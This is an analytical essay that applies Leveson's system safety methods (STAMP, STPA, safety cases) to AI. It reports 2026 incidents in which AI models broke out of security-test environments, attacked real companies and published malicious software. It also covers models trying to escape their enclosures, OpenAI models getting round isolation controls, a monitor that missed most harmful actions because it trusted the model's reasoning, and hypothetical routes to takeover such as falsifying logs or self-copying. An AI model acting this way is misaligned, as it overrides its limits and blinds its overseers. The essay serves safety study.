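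Hendrycks and Mazeika used Leveson's argument against explaining accidents as chains of events to decide which research counts as safety research. Many causes of accidents are indirect, they argue, so work on safety culture, monitoring or the cost of safety features would be excluded if researchers had to name the disaster their work would prevent. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour in an AI system. It can reveal hazards early and trigger an automatic fallback. Better detectors can also reduce alarm fatigue, which made the Tyler operator insensitive to the Therac-25's error messages.

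This argument has a drawback, because researchers can claim some diffuse safety benefit for almost any project, including one that mainly makes AI more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognize this problem and ask researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities.

They adapted their figure of a control structure from Leveson's, and they cite her for the idea that safety emerges from the system as a whole. Much of the rest comes from other sources. Their design principles include redundancy, layered defences, separation of duties, and "least privilege", which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. Engineers in many industries use these principles, and Leveson is sceptical of some of them, backups in particular.

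The mixture is clearer in Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024). The reading list for its safety engineering chapter includes Leveson, Perrow and Nassim Taleb, who writes about "black swans", extreme events that hardly anyone expects. Perrow's influence appears in the discussion of complexity and tight coupling, and Leveson's in the account of STAMP and the warning that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe.

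Rare, extreme events get attention because one of them can outweigh many ordinary accidents. If a record contains many accidents with an impact below 100, adding one with an impact of 10,000 hardly changes the median but can make the average several times larger. A developer who judges an AI system by how it performs on a typical day could therefore miss most of the risk.

Hendrycks also measures reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten and multiplies the expected time before a failure by ten. For most products, further improvement eventually isn't worth the money. But if one failure could end civilization, an extra nine would make civilization's expected lifespan ten times longer, which is a strong reason to keep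 improving reliability. Hendrycks adds that nines measure only the probability of failure, so a game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines even though the car is far more dangerous.

Hendrycks imagines three defences for an AI model: training it to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and having other AI systems watch it. If each stops 90% of the danger that the others let through, the share remaining is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Leveson's objection that defences can fail from a shared cause applies here too. If the conscience and the monitoring systems came out of the same flawed training process, a request that got past one might get past the others, and the share remaining could be close to one in ten.

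Later in the chapter, Hendrycks describes layered-defence models as too simple for many complex systems and presents STAMP as one of the alternatives. He also gives a hypothetical example of a catastrophe that develops without any single dramatic failure. Competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security, someone steals or leaks a powerful model, and a malicious user uses it to release a deadly pathogen. The spending cut contributes to the disaster as the cuts at Bhopal did.

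### STPA applied to AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether analysts could apply STPA to AI without major changes. They chose three very different systems, all in development or use. The first was a Dutch statistical model to warn clinicians of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian program that learns by trial and error to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human approving each dose. The third case covered text-to-image generators that some artists use for storyboards. Rismani did the analyses using published work, meetings with developers, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, and the team checked the results with subject experts.

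The four steps carried over with few adaptations. The sepsis case shows the kind of problem the method can reveal. The model is supposed to alert clinicians before they suspect an infection, but the team preparing the data might include measurements that already reflect a clinician's suspicion. The model would then appear to predict something that staff already knew. The control structure also depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore an alert, it is only feedback, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls them.

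Across the cases, the analysts often found no feedback between the people who built a model and those who had collected its data. They also found it hard to draw a useful system boundary around the model itself, a difficulty that does not arise with a valve, because developers choose a model's data and structure but do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it.

The biggest adaptation was to the list of losses, which included death and injury but also loss of privacy and, for the image generators, loss of creativity and diversity. This makes STPA relevant to far more AI products, but also less exact. An engineer can state precisely when the Therac-25's turntable is out of position, but it is much harder to state when a storyboard tool has made artists less creative, and so harder to write a constraint that would prevent it.

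Rismani and colleagues used their experience to write PHASE, a guideline for analysts without training in system safety. They argue that it reveals hazards that arise between components, includes social harms, links each harm to someone who can prevent it, and helps analysts watch for new hazards as a system changes. These benefits are plausible, but the team that did the analyses also judged their value. Unlike the researchers at the fertilizer plant, who also used HAZOP, the team ran no other method alongside STPA. The study is good evidence that people can use STPA on AI, but it provides little evidence on whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods.

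Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) took on a more speculative problem, "loss of control", in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. AI safety researchers use the term for anything from a powerful AI breaking out of a laboratory to people gradually becoming dependent on machines. Barrett and colleagues thought STAMP could organize these fears within one framework because it already explains accidents as inadequate control. They also pointed out that STPA already covers people, whose thinking is hard to observe and who sometimes deceive. A chief executive, for instance, has to control an organization of thousands that is in some sense more intelligent than any one person. Barrett and colleagues accepted that AI may differ greatly from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive.

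Their framework uses a simple control loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system, send it commands and receive feedback. Barrett and colleagues examined how the AI could cause each part of this loop to fail. In one case, supervisors command the AI to shut down, assuming that it has the goals its designers intended, but it has other goals and obeys only when doing so does not interfere with them. They class this as a fault in the supervisors' process model, like that of the Air Force operator who trusted the "open" light. A human supervisor may also be too slow to give the right command in time.

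An engineer can read the resulting table from a hazard back to its causes, while a policymaker can start from a property of AI, such as its speed, and see what it might lead to. The framework is useful for finding gaps, but system safety and AI safety mean different things by "loss of control". By Leveson's definition, the clinic at Tyler lost control of the Therac-25, although anyone could have unplugged it. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase for AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The table lists hidden goals alongside a misleading indicator light, but it does not show an engineer how to detect hidden goals.

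Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they left out groups of interacting AI agents and AI that improves itself, did not try to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and did not compare their framework with other methods. They leave open whether the framework would work for AI far more intelligent than people.

System safety is also reaching engineers through talks and webcasts. In slides for a 2025 conference on safe and ethical AI, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich (2025) credited Leveson's book with the view that safety is a control problem. In April 2026 the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, offered a webcast on using STPA for systems that include AI (SEI, 2026).

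### Leveson on AI

Leveson has been more wary of AI than many of the people who borrow her methods. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argued that the systems for commanding nuclear weapons should contain no AI at all, and as little software as possible where hardware would be easier to trust. Designers had prevented accidental detonations with simple mechanical devices and kept software out of that task. She considered AI "unassurable", meaning that nobody could justify enough confidence in it, and expected it to remain so for the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis. She also wrote that nuclear command almost never needs AI, and that people want it because it is "sexy" and they expect miracles.

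One of Leveson's examples shows what worries her about software that makes its own choices, although she does not describe it as AI. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software, also doing what it was supposed to do, chose a missile in a better position, which happened to be live.

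Leveson wrote this before today's language models existed, and she was writing about nuclear command, where a mistake could do the most harm. She did not object to all automation. In the same essay she accepted that nuclear command would eventually need software in critical functions, and noted with approval that carmakers were using her methods on autonomous systems.

In her 2026 paper on the process industries, Leveson explains that operators used to control equipment by following set procedures but now mostly supervise automated controllers. This requires harder thinking, and operators make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the system. In the paper's only sentence on AI, she writes that it "will exacerbate all of these problems". She gives no evidence specific to AI, but the prediction follows from her account of mental models. The operators at Moerdijk could not follow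 what a conventional plant was doing, and a controller that its own developers cannot fully explain would be even harder to supervise.

Her position is compatible with using STPA on AI, because an analysis can end in a decision to leave the AI out. Dobbe hopes that system safety will help people decide when AI is a good idea. Barrett and colleagues likewise suggest that designers who try to model a control structure may discover that they cannot control their planned system and should not build it.

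## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an account of four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic did not use STAMP, so the interpretation of the incidents below as a control problem is this report's own, based on the facts Anthropic published.

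### The 2026 incidents as a failure of control

An outside partner had built the tests. Each gave a model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards that block hacking in the public versions.

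The safety constraint was that a model must not act on any system outside the exercise. Isolation from the internet was supposed to enforce it, but no check caught the error in the isolation before the runs began. Similarly, the Therac-25 could turn on its beam without confirming where the turntable was. The exercise lacked a rule that no test may start until someone has confirmed that the environment is sealed. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

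The people in charge also lacked feedback. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and reported them in July. The search missed a fourth case, from January, in which a model had attacked a real target. Anthropic found it only after gathering more transcripts in August, so nobody at the company knew about the attack for about seven months.

Each AI model was itself a controller, and its instructions had given it a false process model. Claude Opus 4.7 fits Leveson's account well. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

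The comparison fits Claude Mythos 5 less well. In the most serious incident, the model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept describing the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence that way at only about 1% of its steps.

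Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Reminders of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when they came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when they came three steps earlier.

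When a controller has a wrong process model, the natural remedy is better feedback. Better feedback changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but hardly changed what it did. STAMP allows for a controller that makes bad decisions despite having a correct process model, but it does not explain why training produced such a controller.

Anthropic's understanding of the incidents also changed. In its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company treated the cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on their statements alone.

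Isolation alone is not enough, because many tasks need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. In that test, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### A component with no fixed use

General-purpose AI resembles Leveson's spacecraft valve because its safety depends on surroundings that its developers do not know. Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. That is literally true, but the same reasoning makes "safe valve" an oxymoron, and engineers routinely install valves in chemical plants. They need a supplier who can state the conditions under which the valve works, and a plant designer who checks that those conditions hold.

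The car industry has a formal version of this arrangement. Its safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier writes down its assumptions and the carmaker later confirms them. An AI developer could likewise publish the conditions in which it tested a model and leave each customer to analyse its own deployment. The STPA studies of sepsis warnings and insulin doses show that analysts can do this for a single use. The arrangement can still go wrong if a written assumption is false, as was the assumption in the security tests that there was no internet access.

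Anthropic's results give some support to analysing each deployment separately. The company studied three incidents in depth, and the filters that screen public use of another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The danger therefore depended heavily on the systems around the model.

But some hazards are present wherever the model is used. Anthropic also gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks, outside security work, that created an incentive to leave their enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in none. A hospital and a bank using Mythos 5 would both have acquired that tendency, much as the Therac-25 inherited a fault from the Therac-20's software, and neither would have been well placed to discover it. Separate analyses of each use therefore depend on the developer's analysis of how the model tends to behave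 across all uses.

Leveson's methods also depend on somebody carrying them out. A hospital can analyse a sepsis model before buying it, but a person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together will not do such an analysis first. Dobbe's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the developer has to do the analysis for users and will not foresee every use.

Incident records could show how much this matters. If nearly all of several hundred serious incidents involving one model came from hazards that the developer or the customer had already listed, analysing deployments one by one would be workable, provided that people acted on the lists. If a large share came from uses that no analysis had covered, Dobbe would be right in practice too.

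### Components that nobody fully understands

Even when the use is known, engineers need to know how the critical parts will behave. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in the assurance of computer systems, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered systems. They accept that this is often difficult. For example, a guard on a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to recognize other vehicles.

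Barrett and colleagues' point that STPA already covers people is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an opaque controller makes the method useless, but it leaves out that engineers know roughly how people fail. They know from decades of experience that pilots get tired and that operators stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that came out a few months ago. People also vary, so a second operator may notice what the first one missed, while two copies of the same model are likely to share a blind spot.

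A model is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because investigators can replay its situation. No accident investigator can return a pilot to the minute before a crash, change one instrument reading and watch what happens a hundred times. Anthropic did the equivalent with Mythos 5, but found that the results were sensitive to the details of the method, and says it puts more trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. Those answers also varied with how the model was asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note.

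Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have not yet supplied the missing understanding. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team has moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how models work. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. For monitoring, Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

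Lindsey also worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, investigators will lose part of the evidence that Anthropic relied on most when it studied the incidents.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) describes more encouraging research by the company Goodfire, which suggests that individual neurons, the small computing units of a model, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' private designs. Knowing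 what a neuron responds to is also far from enough to predict what a model will do after 30 hours of work on an impossible task.

Bloomfield and Rushby's objection holds against any design whose safety depends on the model behaving well. It does not rule out STPA, because an analyst can require a sealed test environment without understanding the model inside it. The method is weaker in its last step, the search for loss scenarios. Anthropic had access to the training data and the model itself but still found no definitive root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

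A blind trial could show whether interpretability is closing this gap. One team would train hidden harmful tendencies into several models. A second team, looking only at the models' internals, would predict the situations in which each model would break a safety constraint. If those predictions were reliable, even for situations unlike any in training, the objection would be much weaker.

### AI that acts on its overseers

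A former risk modeller at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) argues in a 2026 essay on Leveson's book that AI is special because it can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. The Therac-25, by contrast, could mislead its operator but could not argue with her or lobby the FDA. The essayist used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for modelling how people might lose control of AI.

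AI could interfere with the feedback, judgment or commands of any controller in that hierarchy. It could falsify the logs that its developer reads, or copy itself onto computers that the developer does not monitor. It could influence regulators, or the public debate that guides them. If it took over more of the research inside AI companies, fewer employees would be there to notice and report problems. On this view, people would lose control through a series of breaches that made further ones easier. Regulators would be slow to respond because, as Leveson observed, safety standards can take years to change.

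Control structures have always included parties that resist control. Companies lobby their regulators, and AECL told hospitals less than it knew. AI is new in that the system being controlled, at the bottom of the hierarchy, could also resist, and at several levels at once.

So far, the evidence comes from the lower levels. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026). They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems. The essay's examples from higher levels, such as AI that weakens courts or legislatures, are hypothetical.

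Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But when it tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A model's reasoning can therefore make part of its oversight ineffective even when there is no sign that the model intended this.

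STPA can deal with deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. William Young and Leveson extended it to security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). In their approach, the analyst starts from the loss to be prevented and works out which constraints must hold, whether a fault or an attacker threatens them. An interlock that keeps the Therac-25's beam off until the turntable is in position would work against a hacker as well as a programming error, and its designer would not have to predict how a hacker would get in.

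It is harder to say whether analysts could list the unsafe actions of a controller more capable than they are, because they can list them only for the commands they have drawn in the control structure. Nobody drawing the structure of the security tests would have included the public repository that Mythos 5 used, because the models supposedly had no route to it.

Designers can reduce this problem by blocking every channel they have not listed, so that they do not have to foresee how a model would use the unlisted ones. But they cannot block the channels that make the system useful, such as its answers to people and the code it writes. An analyst can specify that a model must not manipulate its supervisors, but building the equivalent of an interlock to enforce that constraint is much harder. STPA therefore looks more useful for containing a very capable AI than for protecting the people who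 have to read its output.

An attack exercise would test this. Analysts would apply STPA to a sealed practice system, and a model more capable than any that had helped them would then try to cause the losses on their list. If every successful attack broke a constraint they had written, the analysts would have foreseen the necessary constraints but failed to enforce them. If some attacks succeeded without breaking any constraint, and these became more common with stronger models, the method would be failing in the way the essay's argument implies.

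### Safety cases and late assurance

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues recommend them for the most advanced AI, to help show decision-makers that it is safe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a model to pass one review before it moves from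 research to staff use and another before release.

Leveson objects to the goal of demonstrating that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people with this goal will notice the evidence that supports them and explain away the rest. She also thinks that assurance often comes too late, when the design is finished and changes are expensive. She wants analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting while designers can still act on the findings.

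Her example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case could have caught this design flaw. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. AECL had made the same kind of inference from the Therac-25's years of use.

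*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the safety argument when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Writers on AI safety cases have mostly tried to justify a release by showing that tests of the finished model found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because it didn't crash in testing. They warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision managers have already made.

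Anthropic's development of Mythos 5 supports the warning about late tests. The company trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

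A safety case based on those tests could have been wrong even if it was honest and well organized. A safety case that covered the whole of development would at least have recorded why Anthropic left the exercises out, and a reviewer might have questioned the weak evidence about laziness. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training therefore answers part of Leveson's objection.

It does not address confirmation bias, and neither do Feakins and colleagues. They begin their own sample argument with the claim that the AI system does not lead to catastrophe and then collect support for it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, but they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety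 cases. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence about using the two together.

Researchers could measure the bias directly by hiding known flaws in an AI system and giving two teams the same evidence about it. One team would argue that the system was safe, and the other would try to show how it could cause harm. If the first team reported as many flaws as the second, Leveson's objection would be much weaker. Developers could add evidence from real projects by publishing how often a safety case had led them to change or stop a training run.
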